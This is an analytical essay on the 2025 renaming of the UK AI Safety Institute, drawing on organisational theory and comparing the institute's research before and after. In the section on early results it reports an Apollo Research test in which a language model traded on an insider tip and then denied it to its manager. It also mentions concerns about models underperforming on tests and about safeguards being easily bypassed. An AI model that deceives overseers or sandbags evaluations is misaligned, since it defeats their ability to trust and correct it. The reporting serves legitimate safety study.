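# Why the UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute: institutional isomorphism and a change of name without a change of government

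## The institute and the announcement of February 2025

The AI Security Institute is a research body inside the British government that tests the most capable AI systems and studies their risks. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that had taken office the previous July, renamed it and assured the public that its work would stay the same. Both names are abbreviated to AISI. Possible causes of the change lie in London, in Washington and at an international summit in Paris that had ended three days earlier.

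### A research body without regulatory powers

The institute's researchers examine "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. They measure how much a model could help someone carry out a cyber-attack, how easily a user can get round its safeguards, and whether it can evade the people meant to control it. They do much of this before a company releases the model. The institute has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing resources, according to its *About* page. It also publishes some of its testing software. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several other national institutes already use one of these tools, a framework named Inspect.

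The institute cannot require anything of an AI company. The UK government's founding policy paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), said that it was "not a regulator", would not certify any system as safe and would not be responsible for decisions to release one. A committee of MPs repeated in November 2026 that the institute is not a regulator, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of statutory powers over access to models as one of ten gaps in the country's framework for AI safety. Companies let the institute test unreleased models because they choose to. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call this reliance on goodwill, and only legislation could replace it. The institute therefore has more reason than a regulator to care how its name sounds to the companies and governments it works with.

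The institute belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026. That month Andy Burnham succeeded Keir Starmer as Labour prime minister and abolished the department while appointing his first cabinet (Ball, 2026, *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*). *Machinery of Government changes*, the UK government's fact sheet on the reorganisation, assigns the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, where it kept its name.

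### Four names in two years

The name announced in February 2025 was the body's fourth. Sunak's government first announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in March 2023 ("foundation models" are large AI systems with many uses, such as the one behind ChatGPT) and gave it £100 million on 24 April. Safety was only part of its purpose. In the UK government's press release on the funding, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, ministers also promised to build "sovereign" national capability, spread the technology through the economy, and fund infrastructure and public service procurement. They modelled the taskforce on the successful COVID-19 Vaccine Taskforce. The technology investor Ian Hogarth became chair in June, as the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* records, and remained chair under each later name.

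On 7 September 2023 the government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. Ministers said in the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023) that the new name acknowledged the taskforce's role in evaluating risk at the frontier of AI, including from systems that might threaten public safety and global security. In his first progress report, published the same day (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023), Hogarth wrote that he had found a single frontier AI researcher in a department of roughly 1,500 civil servants when he arrived. Eleven weeks later he had a team with more than 50 years of combined experience and an advisory board of seven. Three of the board's members came from national security: the director of GCHQ (the signals intelligence agency), the deputy national security adviser, and the government's chief scientific adviser for national security.

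The third name followed within two months. In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter to the chair of a House of Lords committee, Kyle's Conservative predecessor Michelle Donelan (2023) wrote that Sunak had announced the AI Safety Institute on 26 October and that the government had published its functions and scope on 2 November. That was the closing day of the AI Safety Summit, which Sunak had convened at Bletchley Park. The taskforce's research team became the core of the institute. The department kept the taskforce's other jobs, which were finding uses for AI in public services and building up national capability.

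A newsletter at the time joked about the body's "bevy of names". The Center for AI Safety wrote in *National Institutions for AI Safety* that its purpose under every name had been to evaluate, discuss and mitigate AI risks. That is only partly right, because the taskforce of April 2023 was as much an industrial programme as a safety one. The 2023 renamings came as the body turned into a specialist research organisation, and each time ministers could point to a part of its job that the new name described better.

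The remit of November 2023 was wide. At the launch, in the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, ministers described a range of risks that ran from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the loss of human control over AI. The policy paper of the same day set out four areas for early testing:

- dual-use capabilities, such as help with cybercrime or with biological and chemical weapons;
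- societal impacts, among them manipulation, biased outputs and systemic discrimination;
- the safety and security of the systems themselves, including how well their safeguards hold;
- loss of control, for instance through models that deceive their operators or copy themselves.

The UK government also stated in the paper that "both AI safety and security are in scope". It defined AI safety as understanding, preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether deliberate or accidental, and whether physical, psychological, social or economic. It defined AI security as only the protection of AI systems from attackers who might disrupt, damage or steal them. Under these definitions, a terrorist's use of a chatbot to design a weapon came under AI safety.

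### What Kyle announced in Munich

Kyle announced the institute's fourth name at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of political leaders, ministers and defence officials. The main texts of the announcement are his speech and his department's press release, which differ in places. Two of the best-known phrases about the renaming appear only in the press release.

Kyle's speech, *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, began with economic opportunity and the government's plans for growth, then turned to the risks that might stop people from adopting AI. He spoke of state-sponsored hackers who used AI to write malicious code, and of criminals who had stolen $25 million by impersonating bank officials on a video call. The institute's researchers had also got past the safeguards of every model they had tested. Kyle described these as risks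 to the British people, their way of life and the country's stability. He then announced the institute's new name, which he said "brings us into line with what most people would expect" of such an institute. He said its staff were scientists who were not looking into freedom of speech or deciding what counts as bias.

Three practical measures came with the new name. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, on crimes that people commit with AI. Its first subjects included AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, reports of which had quadrupled in a year. The institute would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the research arm of the Ministry of Defence, to assess frontier models for scientific capabilities with both civilian and military uses. Kyle had also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from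 any country, whether or not their makers release them openly. The government would share the results with allies but not discuss them in public.

Despite the talk of hackers and criminals, Kyle still included loss of control, the risk most often associated with the word "safety". He said that the institute's researchers wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control, and that losing control of advanced systems would be "catastrophic". He used "security" broadly, to cover grave dangers to the country whatever their source, whereas ministers in 2023 had used it to mean protecting AI systems from attack. Nearly everything he listed had been part of "safety" fifteen months earlier.

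In the press release, the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, officials wrote that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle said in the same release, "The work of the AI Security Institute won't change". The two statements seem inconsistent, because biased outputs had been on the list of testing priorities in 2023. Kyle immediately went on to mention a "renewed focus", and elsewhere in the release officials described a "reset" and a "revitalised" institute. Hogarth stressed continuity and said that the focus had been on security from the start. What they said that day does not establish whether the work changed. The release also covered a cooperation agreement between the government and the AI company Anthropic.

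### The reasons given to Parliament

Ten days later, on 24 February, Kyle explained the new name to Parliament in two documents. One was a letter to Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chaired the Commons committee that scrutinised his department. In it, Kyle (2025) said the name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, by which he meant chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He also said it matched what the public expected of such an organisation. He added that bias and freedom of speech would not be neglected, because other parts of his department dealt with them. He cited the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a scheme that supports technical and social remedies for discrimination by AI systems, and the department's work on AI assurance, which means checking that systems are fit to use.

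The other document, a written statement to both Houses, placed more emphasis on continuity. In *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) wrote that the name better reflected the team's essential remit and "the priorities they have always focussed on". In the press release of 14 February, national security and protection from crime were to "become founding principles" of the British approach to AI from that day. In the statement of 24 February, they would "continue to be a driving principle". Over those ten days, the government went from presenting the renaming as a new beginning to presenting it as a correction to the label.

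Kyle did not give American policy or the Paris summit as a reason in any of these texts. That is weak evidence that neither influenced him, since a minister who had acted with another government in mind would be unlikely to say so to Parliament. However, his stated reason does not explain the timing. If the institute had always concentrated on security, the old name was as inaccurate in July 2024, when he took over the department, as it was in February 2025.

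### The puzzle

The most familiar explanation for renaming a public agency is a change in its political principals, the term political scientists use for the elected politicians it answers to. A new party wins power, inherits an organisation associated with its predecessor, and gives it a new direction and name. At first sight the institute fits this explanation, because a Conservative prime minister created it and presented it at his own summit, and a Labour minister renamed it.

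The arrival of a new government and minister does not explain the timing well. Labour took office on 5 July 2024, and Kyle became technology secretary the same day, but he did not rename the institute until 14 February 2025, 224 days later. When he did, he said that he was not redirecting its work.

A shift in ministers' own priorities during the winter of 2024–25 is a more plausible explanation for the delay than the ordinary slowness of a new administration, because renaming the body had never taken long. Sunak's ministers did it twice in the autumn of 2023, and Burnham's first week in 2026 shows how fast a prime minister can rearrange whole departments. If so, the renaming is explained by whatever shifted those priorities rather than by the change of government. The institute also kept its name in July 2026, when it acquired a new prime minister and a new parent department, which is a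 further reason for caution about attributing the renaming to a change of government.

An account of the renaming therefore has to explain why it happened in February 2025 and not in the summer of 2024, why ministers chose the word "security", and why they changed the name at all if they meant to leave the work as it was. The relevant events fall within eleven months.

- **4–5 July 2024:** Labour wins the general election. Starmer becomes prime minister and appoints Kyle.
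- **5 November 2024:** Donald Trump wins the US presidential election.
- **13 January 2025:** Starmer launches the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a programme for economic growth through AI.
- **20 January 2025:** Trump takes office and revokes his predecessor Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety.
- **10–11 February 2025:** Governments meet at the AI Action Summit in Paris. Britain and the United States decline to sign the closing declaration.
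- **14 February 2025:** Kyle renames the institute in Munich.
- **24 February 2025:** Kyle gives Parliament his reasons.
- **3 June 2025:** The US Commerce Department renames its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

The change of name has five possible causes. British ministers may have imitated the new administration in Washington, which disliked the language of AI safety. They may have acted under pressure, or to forestall it, because Britain depends on the United States as an ally and on American companies for access to frontier models. The officials and researchers around the institute may already have seen the gravest AI risks as security problems, so the new name reflected a view they already held. The Paris summit may have persuaded ministers that "safety" had lost its appeal abroad, or given them an opportunity to drop the word. Finally, the government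 may have acted for domestic reasons, because its economic plans depended on AI and it wanted the institute to have a name that did not suggest slowing growth.

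## How organisations grow alike, and what the theory predicts about a name

Three of the five possible causes correspond to mechanisms in a theory of organisations that the American sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell set out in *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983). The paper explains institutional isomorphism, the process by which organisations in one field come to resemble each other in order to seem legitimate, whether or not this makes them work better. It attributes the process to pressure from organisations they depend on, imitation under uncertainty, and standards that professionals share. Any of these influences could have reached London through the Paris summit. The ministers' growth agenda is a rival explanation that does not depend on any of them.

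### Why organisations resemble each other

DiMaggio and Powell proposed that organisations of the same kind grow alike partly because they need acceptance and support as well as results, and so adapt to what others expect a proper organisation to look like. Earlier explanations relied on efficiency. In the early twentieth century the German sociologist Max Weber argued that bureaucracy spread because it was efficient, so competition between firms and between states favoured those that adopted it. *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* (Boxenbaum and Jonsson, 2017) summarises two later versions of the efficiency argument. Organisations with similar tasks may arrive at similar solutions, or competition may eliminate the ones that do not. DiMaggio and Powell thought that neither version explained why organisations went on growing alike when the changes did not make them more efficient.

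These expectations arise within an organisational field, which DiMaggio and Powell defined as a recognised area of activity made up of the main suppliers, consumers, regulators and organisations that provide similar services. The institute's field includes other AI institutes, their governments, AI companies and security agencies. A field takes shape as its members deal with each other more often, form coalitions and hierarchies, exchange more information and come to see themselves as part of a common enterprise. DiMaggio and Powell expected organisations to be most alike where this process had gone furthest. The institute was fifteen months old in February 2025, so the conventions for national AI institutes were still new, while those for government departments and security agencies were long established.

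### Pressure, imitation and professional standards

Coercive isomorphism occurs when an organisation depends on a stronger one for money, permission, information or something else, and takes the form the stronger one expects in order to keep that support. The sociologist Jens Beckert, in *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited* (2010), quotes DiMaggio and Powell's definition, which covers "both formal and informal pressures" and the cultural expectations of the surrounding society. In one of their examples, neighbourhood organisations in American cities set up hierarchies to win support from hierarchical donors, although many of these groups believed in participatory democracy. Beckert also cites the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, which make credit conditional on reforms.

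Anticipatory compliance is an extreme case of informal pressure, in which the weaker party guesses what the stronger one wants and does it before anyone asks. This is hard to prove because there is no request for a researcher to find.

Mimetic isomorphism occurs when people in an organisation are uncertain and copy another organisation that seems successful or legitimate. They may not understand their technology well, have clear goals, or know how others will judge them. DiMaggio and Powell's main example was Japan in the late nineteenth century, whose government sent officials to study the courts, army and police in France and the navy and postal service in Britain. According to Beckert, imitation also protects leaders, because if a copied policy fails they can say that others would have done the same. He cites the American cities that adopted New York's "zero tolerance" policing in the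 1990s, although researchers had not established that it reduced crime.

Beckert adds that politicians sometimes present a reform as another country's model so that voters will not suspect them of serving their own side, as reformers in Eastern Europe did in the early 1990s. This tactic differs from quietly copying a stronger ally because it works only if the politician names the model in public.

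Normative isomorphism comes from the professions. People with the same training learn the same ways of defining problems and ideas about good practice. They then move between organisations, meet at conferences and recruit people like themselves, until their organisations make similar choices without anyone requiring it. DiMaggio and Powell cited research on school superintendents in Wisconsin, whose backgrounds and outlooks were so alike that nobody could predict who would advance further.

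DiMaggio and Powell acknowledged that the three mechanisms often work together, and their Japanese example shows how hard they can be to separate. Beckert notes that foreign powers would recognise Japan as a sovereign state only if it reformed its institutions. The Japanese officials who chose European models were therefore also under pressure to choose something European.

Both pressure and professional influence shaped Germany's adoption of competition law after the Second World War. Beckert takes the case from research by Sigrid Quack and Marie-Laure Djelic. Until 1945 cartels had largely organised competition in German industry. The American occupation authorities wanted a law against them, and found allies in the Freiburg School, a small group of German economists who already opposed cartels. The authorities sponsored training and visits to the United States for these economists and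 brought them into positions where they could help draft the law. Parliament passed it in 1957. A community of specialists then formed around the law and promoted similar rules at European level. A researcher who interviewed only the specialists of the 1960s might well have concluded that Germany's competition policy came from professional conviction alone.

### What makes an organisation susceptible

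DiMaggio and Powell put forward twelve hypotheses, six about individual organisations and six about whole fields. The following bear most directly on the institute.

- The more an organisation depends on another, the more similar it will become to it in structure, climate and focus.
- The more uncertain the relationship between an organisation's methods and its results, the more it will model itself on organisations that it considers successful.
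- The more ambiguous its goals, the more it will do so.
- The fewer alternative models organisations in a field can see, the faster they will become alike.
- The more an organisation's managers take part in trade and professional associations, the more it will resemble others in its field.

The institute met several of these conditions. It depended on companies for access to unreleased models, its methods were new and of uncertain value, and its remit in 2023 ranged from biased outputs to loss of control. DiMaggio and Powell's hypotheses therefore imply that it was more susceptible to outside influence than an established agency with a settled remit. They do not explain the date of the name change. The same conditions existed when Labour took office in July 2024, so an explanation also needs an event that prompted the change.

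The hypotheses about modelling also require something to copy that already exists, or that the organisation's leaders expect to exist soon. In practice, a party that depends on a stronger one can drop a word the stronger one dislikes without having any American, French or other body to copy, even though DiMaggio and Powell formulated dependence in terms of resemblance.

### Changing the form and keeping the work

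Kyle's assurance that the institute's work would not change suggests a different part of the theory. Six years before DiMaggio and Powell's article, Meyer and Rowan (1977) described in *Institutionalized Organizations* how an organisation can satisfy outsiders without changing what its staff do. They distinguished an organisation's formal structure, including its departments, job titles and stated goals, from its daily activities. They argued that much of this structure follows widely held beliefs about how a modern organisation should look. They called these beliefs "myths" because organisations adopt them without testing whether they work, though the beliefs may be true.

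An organisation that follows the accepted forms gains support, but the forms may get in the way of its work or contradict each other. Meyer and Rowan concluded that organisations deal with these problems by decoupling, which means that managers keep the expected structure but let staff work as practical needs require. Managers also avoid close inspection, which would reveal the gap between the structure and the work. Meyer and Rowan gave the example of companies that pay for econometric analyses because these reassure investors, even if nobody in the company reads or believes them.

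Meyer and Rowan wrote that "affixing the right labels to activities can change them into valuable services", and that the words an organisation uses to describe its goals give outsiders a reason to trust it. They expected decoupling in organisations whose results are hard for outsiders to judge, including research and development units and government bureaucracies. The institute is both, so on their account a new name could win it support while its researchers carried on as before.

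Kyle's openness fits this account less well. Meyer and Rowan thought that organisations would damage their legitimacy by admitting that their form doesn't match their work. Decoupling depends on outsiders assuming in good faith that the form means something. A minister who changes a name to please an audience weakens the gesture if he tells the same audience that nothing else will change. Kyle's statement is easier to understand if he was addressing two audiences, for example a foreign government that disliked "safety" and British researchers who feared for their projects, or if he believed that the new name described the existing work better.

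Correcting an inaccurate label is the opposite of decoupling, although both involve a new name and unchanged work. A correction brings the name closer to the work, while a government that decouples chooses a name for its effect on an audience, whether or not it fits. Telling the two apart requires knowing what the institute's researchers were doing before February 2025 and how well the word "safety" described it.

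The two founding articles also lead to different expectations about what happens after a change of form. *Uninhibited Institutionalisms* contrasts Meyer and Rowan's emphasis on ceremony with the view DiMaggio and Powell had developed by 1991, in which shared patterns of thought guide people's choices. An organisation that adopts a form for show can leave its work unchanged. But if the institute's staff could now think of AI risk only as a security matter, the change would affect which projects they chose. A purely symbolic renaming is therefore more consistent with outside pressure, and with some kinds of imitation, than with a deep change in professional thinking.

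Christine Oliver, a Canadian organisational theorist, thought that such accounts left too little room for choice. In *Strategic Responses to Institutional Processes* (1991), she described five responses to outside expectations. An organisation can acquiesce by following habit, copying others or deliberately complying. It can compromise by bargaining or by meeting part of a demand. It can avoid the demand, for instance by concealing that it has not complied or by shielding its work from scrutiny. Decoupling is a form of avoidance. The organisation can also defy the demand openly, or try to manipulate the people who make it by winning them over or changing what they expect.

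Oliver expected organisations to comply when doing so promised legitimacy or efficiency, and when they depended heavily on whoever was asking. She expected more resistance when they faced many audiences with conflicting demands. A British technology secretary had to satisfy Parliament, AI companies, safety researchers and allied governments, who did not all want the same thing. On Oliver's reasoning, these conflicting demands would make a partial gesture, such as renaming the institute but leaving its testing programme intact, more likely than full compliance, even if Britain depended heavily on Washington.

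### Names as a form of conformity

Most research on isomorphism concerns structures and practices, but Mary Ann Glynn and Rikki Abzug applied the idea to names. Their paper *Institutionalizing identity* (2002) introduced the term "symbolic isomorphism" for the resemblance between an organisation's symbols and those of others in its field. They reviewed how naming patterns had changed over time and carried out two studies, one on why organisations choose conforming names and one on the consequences. The first examined 1,600 name changes to see how conformity shapes an organisation's identity. Its size makes it good evidence that naming follows conventions as well as individual taste. However, it covered only corporate names, which companies choose for themselves, and a minister chose the institute's name.

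Symbolic isomorphism does not straightforwardly predict the February 2025 name change. The American institute still had "safety" in its name, so Kyle's decision made the two institutes' names less alike. If the relevant field is national AI institutes, the simplest form of the theory predicts that he would have kept the old name. A modified version could still explain the change if the institute was conforming to a different part of its field, such as national security agencies, or if the word "safety" had lost its value in the field and the institute was early to drop a convention that others would drop later.

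In *When Good Names Go Bad*, Glynn and Marquis (2004) found that a valuable name can become a liability within a few years. They studied companies that added "dot-com" to their names in 1998 and 1999, at the height of enthusiasm for internet businesses, when the label signalled membership of a promising industry. Their first study followed the software retailer Egghead, the first company to make the change. Their second compared the legitimacy of dot-com companies after the crash in internet shares, using both public perceptions and financial valuations.

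The parallel with "safety" is imperfect. When share prices crashed, everyone in the market learned the same bad news about dot-com companies. In the winter of 2024–25, people disagreed about AI safety, and the new American administration's dislike of the term did not prove that British voters or researchers disliked it. If the word had lost legitimacy, it had done so only with particular audiences. This kind of explanation has to identify those audiences and show that British ministers cared about their opinion. The same research also suggests that ministers had a motive to move early, because an organisation suffers for as long as it keeps a discredited name.

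### Evidence from schools and public bodies

Public bodies might conform more than companies, because they answer to politicians and their results are often hard to measure. Peter Frumkin and Joseph Galaskiewicz tested this idea in *Institutional Isomorphism and Public Sector Organizations* (2004). They used the National Organizations Study, a survey of American workplaces, to compare government bodies with businesses and non-profit organisations. Government bodies were more susceptible to all three kinds of pressure, which had more sporadic effects on businesses and non-profits. These findings are statistical associations between an organisation's circumstances and its structure, so they support a general expectation about public agencies but cannot identify the cause of any single reform.

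British evidence is more mixed. Boxenbaum and Jonsson report that Rachel Ashworth, George Boyne and Rick Delbridge (2009) measured isomorphism in UK public organisations both as compliance (whether they moved in the direction that the pressure required) and as convergence (whether they ended up closer to a common practice). They found a high degree of compliance and much less convergence. Both findings can hold because organisations that start in different places can all move in the required direction and remain as far apart as before.

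This distinction helps with the difficulty about the American name. A British renaming that pleased Washington would count as compliance even though it left the two institutes with different names. It would count as convergence only once the Americans had changed their institute's name to something similar.

Research on schools suggests that organisations conform most in the parts furthest from their practical work. John Meyer, Richard Scott and David Strang (1987) found that the higher levels of American school administration were more alike in structure than the lower levels, which are closer to teaching. If research institutes behave the same way, outside influence should appear first in names, ministerial speeches and organisation charts, and later or never in the choice of experiments. Changes of form can still reach the work eventually. Lauren Edelman (1992) found that American employment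 equity laws led organisations to change their structures first and their practices later, although the organisations had considerable influence over what counted as compliance. Boxenbaum and Jonsson discuss both studies.

Not every field becomes more uniform. Boxenbaum and Jonsson also cite Matthew Kraatz and Edward Zajac (1996), who found that American colleges' programmes became less alike as higher education matured. The reviewers write that after three decades of research, scholars still disagreed about which features should become similar, at what level and by what measure. That makes the theory hard to refute, because a researcher who finds no similarity in organisations' work can look for it in their structures, and then in their names.

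### Objections to the theory

Mark Mizruchi and Lisa Fein argued in *The Social Construction of Organizational Knowledge* (1999) that researchers had read DiMaggio and Powell selectively. They examined how articles in leading journals had used the theory and found a disproportionate focus on imitation. When one organisation adopted another's practice, researchers often inferred that it had copied, though coercion or professional norms could have produced the same pattern. Mizruchi and Fein linked this preference to a wider tendency in North American research to neglect power. Their criticism is quite relevant to the institute, because saying that Britain copied America could overlook the pressure that a much stronger government can exert.

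The criticism is of researchers' habits, and better evidence can answer it. Mary Still and David Strang (2009), whose work Boxenbaum and Jonsson describe, followed one bank's efforts to learn from other firms. The bank chose to copy prestigious firms and firms from which it had recruited executives. This is stronger evidence of imitation than a similarity between two practices, because it shows which firms the decision-makers were watching and how they learned about them. It also shows imitation and professional networks working together, since the recruits brought knowledge of their former employers.

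Beckert makes the more basic objection that each of the three mechanisms can also keep organisations different, or make them more so. A powerful state may have no interest in making a weaker one resemble it, as when colonial powers gave their subjects fewer political rights than citizens at home. Local institutions may have defenders strong enough to resist. Uncertainty leads to imitation only if the model seems legitimate. German lawmakers in the early twentieth century, for example, rejected a British type of estate tax as culturally alien, without much regard to its economic effects. Professionals in different countries may also have learned to see the same problem differently. Beckert adds competition as a fourth mechanism. Countries that compete for investment may copy each other's rules or look for a niche where they can offer something distinctive.

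A theory that allows for both similarity and difference is of little use unless it specifies when to expect each. Beckert accepts that DiMaggio and Powell set out only to explain similarity, but he lists conditions that favour each outcome. Convergence is favoured by a strong outside power, a model that local actors find attractive, and shared ways of thinking across borders. Divergence is favoured by strong domestic defenders, poor fit with other institutions, and a power holder who does not care. He admits that these conditions are still rather vague, but they raise concrete questions about the institute, such as whether anyone in Washington cared what it was called.

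The change of name may also have had domestic causes. Schneiberg and Clemens say the first methodological challenge in this kind of research is to compare outside influences with factors at or below the level of the organisation. Evidence of American influence on the institute is therefore incomplete until one has asked whether British ministers would have made the same change for their own purposes. A researcher who begins with the theory of isomorphism may overlook that possibility, because the theory is about what organisations take from their surroundings.

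### How evidence can separate the causes

All three mechanisms can produce the same visible result, a new name that suits a powerful ally. Evidence helps to choose between two causes only if it is more likely under one than the other.

The timing of the renaming does not help a researcher choose between imitation and dependence if it was equally likely under both. Suppose, for illustration, that these are the only possible causes, that only one of them operated, and that she begins by giving imitation a probability of 60% and dependence 40%. She then learns that the renaming came after Trump's election, an order of events that had an 80% probability under either cause. Multiplying gives 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48 for imitation and 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.32 for dependence. Dividing each by their sum, 0.80, gives 60% and 40% again. The timing might still count against a third cause under which it was less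 likely.

Now suppose she searches for a record of an American official asking for the change, and the chance of finding one is 20% if dependence was the cause and 2% if it was imitation. If she finds the record, the products are 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.08 and 0.60 × 0.02 = 0.012, and the probability of dependence rises from 40% to 87%. If she finds nothing, it falls only to about 35%. The absence of a record is weak evidence against dependence because informal pressure seldom leaves a public trace.

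The table lists what one would expect to find under each of the five causes. More than one cause may have contributed, and some of the expectations overlap, but the differences between the rows can help to distinguish the causes.

| Possible cause | Timing | Need for a model | Channel of influence | Name and work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the United States (mimetic) | After an American example becomes visible, while British ministers are uncertain what to do | Yes: an American body, policy or vocabulary to copy | Ministers and officials watch Washington; no request is necessary | The name follows the model; the work follows only if the copying goes deeper |
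| Dependence on Washington and American companies (coercive) | After a sign of displeasure, or before a decision on something Britain wants | No: it is enough to know what the stronger party dislikes | Requests, conditions and hints, or British guesses about American wishes | The smallest change that satisfies the other side, probably to the name |
| Shared professional ideas about security (normative) | Gradual, in step with recruitment and careers; no particular week | No single model, but a common vocabulary among specialists | Staff, advisers, training and professional meetings | The work moves towards security first, or was always there, and the name catches up |
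| The Paris summit | During the preparations for the summit or within days of it | No, though other governments' choice of words could serve as one | Negotiations, speeches and contacts between delegations | The name and the diplomacy change; technical testing continues |
| Ministers' growth agenda | After domestic economic decisions, whatever happens abroad | No | The prime minister, the technology secretary and their advisers | The name stops suggesting a brake on growth; work that helps people adopt AI continues |

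## What changed in the institute's work

On 14 February 2025 officials closed the AI Safety Institute's entry in the UK government's online register of public bodies and gave the reason as a change of name. The institute remained the same administrative body, and most of its research continued. Its staff kept testing whether models could help people build weapons or carry out cyber-attacks, and kept studying how humans might lose control of AI systems. The institute dropped bias from its research priorities, but it had begun to rank bias lower a year earlier, under the Conservatives.

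### The research programme before February 2025

In the founding paper of November 2023, the UK government suggested research projects as well as the four areas for early tests. The projects included techniques for finding bias in training data and ways to reduce the "filter bubble" effects of personalised assistants. Officials expected to judge some effects on society only after a model's release, from usage data and incident reports.

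The institute had about two dozen researchers when it published its approach to evaluations on 9 February 2024. There, the AI Safety Institute (2024) kept the four areas but described two of them more narrowly. Under misuse, it would focus on chemical and biological capabilities and cyber-attacks, because these could cause large-scale harm. The founding paper had also included persuasion and disinformation campaigns under misuse. Under societal impacts, it would study how AI systems affect the people who interact with them, and which tasks people use them for at work and in private. This description no longer mentioned bias, although the same document contained two studies of it.

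Most of the early results concerned security in the broad sense that Kyle later used. Experts from Trail of Bits, a cyber security company, divided a cyber-attack into tasks and compared the performance of language models with that of specialists. They judged that the models of the time could help a novice with a limited number of these tasks. The institute's own researchers put 101 microbiology questions to models from 2021 to 2023 and found that accuracy rose from about 5% to 60%. Working with the company Faculty AI, they also found that users could get past a model's safeguards immediately with basic prompts, or in a couple of hours with more sophisticated methods.

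The institute's programme covered loss of control from the beginning. For the Bletchley summit, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, put a language model in charge of a fictional company's share portfolio and had a simulated colleague pass it inside information. The model traded on the tip 70% of the time and often denied having the tip when its manager asked. The institute's staff cautioned that this single example did not show how often models would behave this way in real use. They planned to test whether AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, could copy themselves or speed up the development of more capable AI.

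Both bias studies were the institute's own work. In one, researchers repeated an experiment by Bianchi and colleagues, who had found that image generators produce stereotyped pictures of people. Newer models did the same. In the other, they had a language model act as a friend recommending careers to invented teenagers, whose profiles differed in sex or in their parents' occupations. When a teenager interested in French and history had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time and a historian 4% of the time. When the parents were less affluent, it recommended diplomat 13% of the time and historian 74%. The researchers chose career advice because differences in earnings would give the bias a measurable cost.

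However, they planned to move away from bias and wrote that later work on societal impacts would pay particular attention to psychological effects and effects on what people believe. The AI Safety Institute announced in its third progress report that Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, would lead this work. The institute did not drop bias at once. Meyer (2025) pointed out in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, an article in Fortune, that it had invited grant applications on societal topics such as the manipulation of public opinion and the effects of biased AI in transport and emergency services.

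### The programme after the change of name

The institute published a new research agenda less than three months after Kyle's announcement. The trade association techUK (2025) summarised it on 6 May under three headings: the most pressing risks, better testing methods, and "alignment and control", meaning technical work to keep AI systems safe and under human oversight. The institute also supports outside researchers working on alignment and control through a funding programme, the Alignment Project.

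The AI Security Institute set out six areas of risk in the agenda and said the list might change. Cyber misuse, dual-use science and criminal misuse concern people who use AI to do harm. "Autonomous systems" covers AI that escapes control or acts harmfully without meaningful human oversight. "Societal resilience" covers risks that arise as people deploy AI across the economy and society. *UK AI Security Institute research agenda published*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, defines the remaining area, "human influence", as AI that manipulates, persuades or deceives people, or influences them without their noticing.

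The institute also kept its methods. According to Burges Salmon, one line of research was meant to make sure that models perform at their best during tests, since testers will underestimate the danger of a capable model that performs poorly. The founding paper had described the same problem. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public analysis of trends in AI capabilities, draws on evaluations going back to November 2023. It has chapters on loss of control and on "societal impacts", the label used in 2023.

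The table compares the two periods. The earlier column is based on the founding paper, the 2024 approach to evaluations and the 2024 progress report. The later column is based on the 2025 agenda and on what the institute and ministers published up to the end of 2026.

| Area | November 2023 to early 2025 | After February 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber-attacks | Tests of how far models help a novice attacker | "Cyber misuse"; tests of new models, including on simulated attacks with many steps | Continued |
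| Chemistry and biology | Tests of scientific knowledge and help with weapons | "Dual-use science", with the defence laboratory Dstl as a partner | Continued, with closer links to defence |
| Other crime | Cybercrime within misuse; no separate team | "Criminal misuse", with a team working alongside the Home Office on fraud and child sexual abuse | Expanded |
| Loss of control | Tests of deception, self-copying and the ability to build better AI | "Autonomous systems"; research on alignment and control | Continued |
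| Safeguards | Attempts to get past models' protections | Further testing, and research on stronger protections | Continued |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Part of misuse and societal impacts | "Human influence"; a large study in the journal *Science* | Continued under a new heading |
| Wider effects on society | Part of societal impacts | "Societal resilience", with its own team | Continued under a new heading |
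| Bias and discrimination | A named priority in 2023; two studies by early 2024 | No area of its own; ministers assign it to other programmes | Dropped as a priority |
| Technical staff | 23 researchers in February 2024 | More than 100 by 2026 | Grew |

The institute's published research is a better guide to its work than its list of priorities, since an organisation can keep an unwelcome subject on its website after most of the staff have moved to something else. The institute continued to publish in the areas that sound least like national security. According to its home page, its researchers reported in *Science* on large-scale experiments into how conversational AI persuades people, a subject close to the "impacts on democracy" that the founding paper had promised to study. In April 2026, according to the institute's list of publications, its human influence team wrote about sycophancy,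 the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear. The following month the institute began a partnership with Microsoft that included research on societal resilience.

The Societal Resilience Team has an especially wide brief, including some risks that few people would associate with the word "security". On a page describing its work, the AI Security Institute mentions schools where AI tools undermine learning, financial firms whose AI agents might destabilise one another, and operators of essential services who rely on incorrect outputs. The team monitors how organisations use AI in such settings and gives the government risk assessments.

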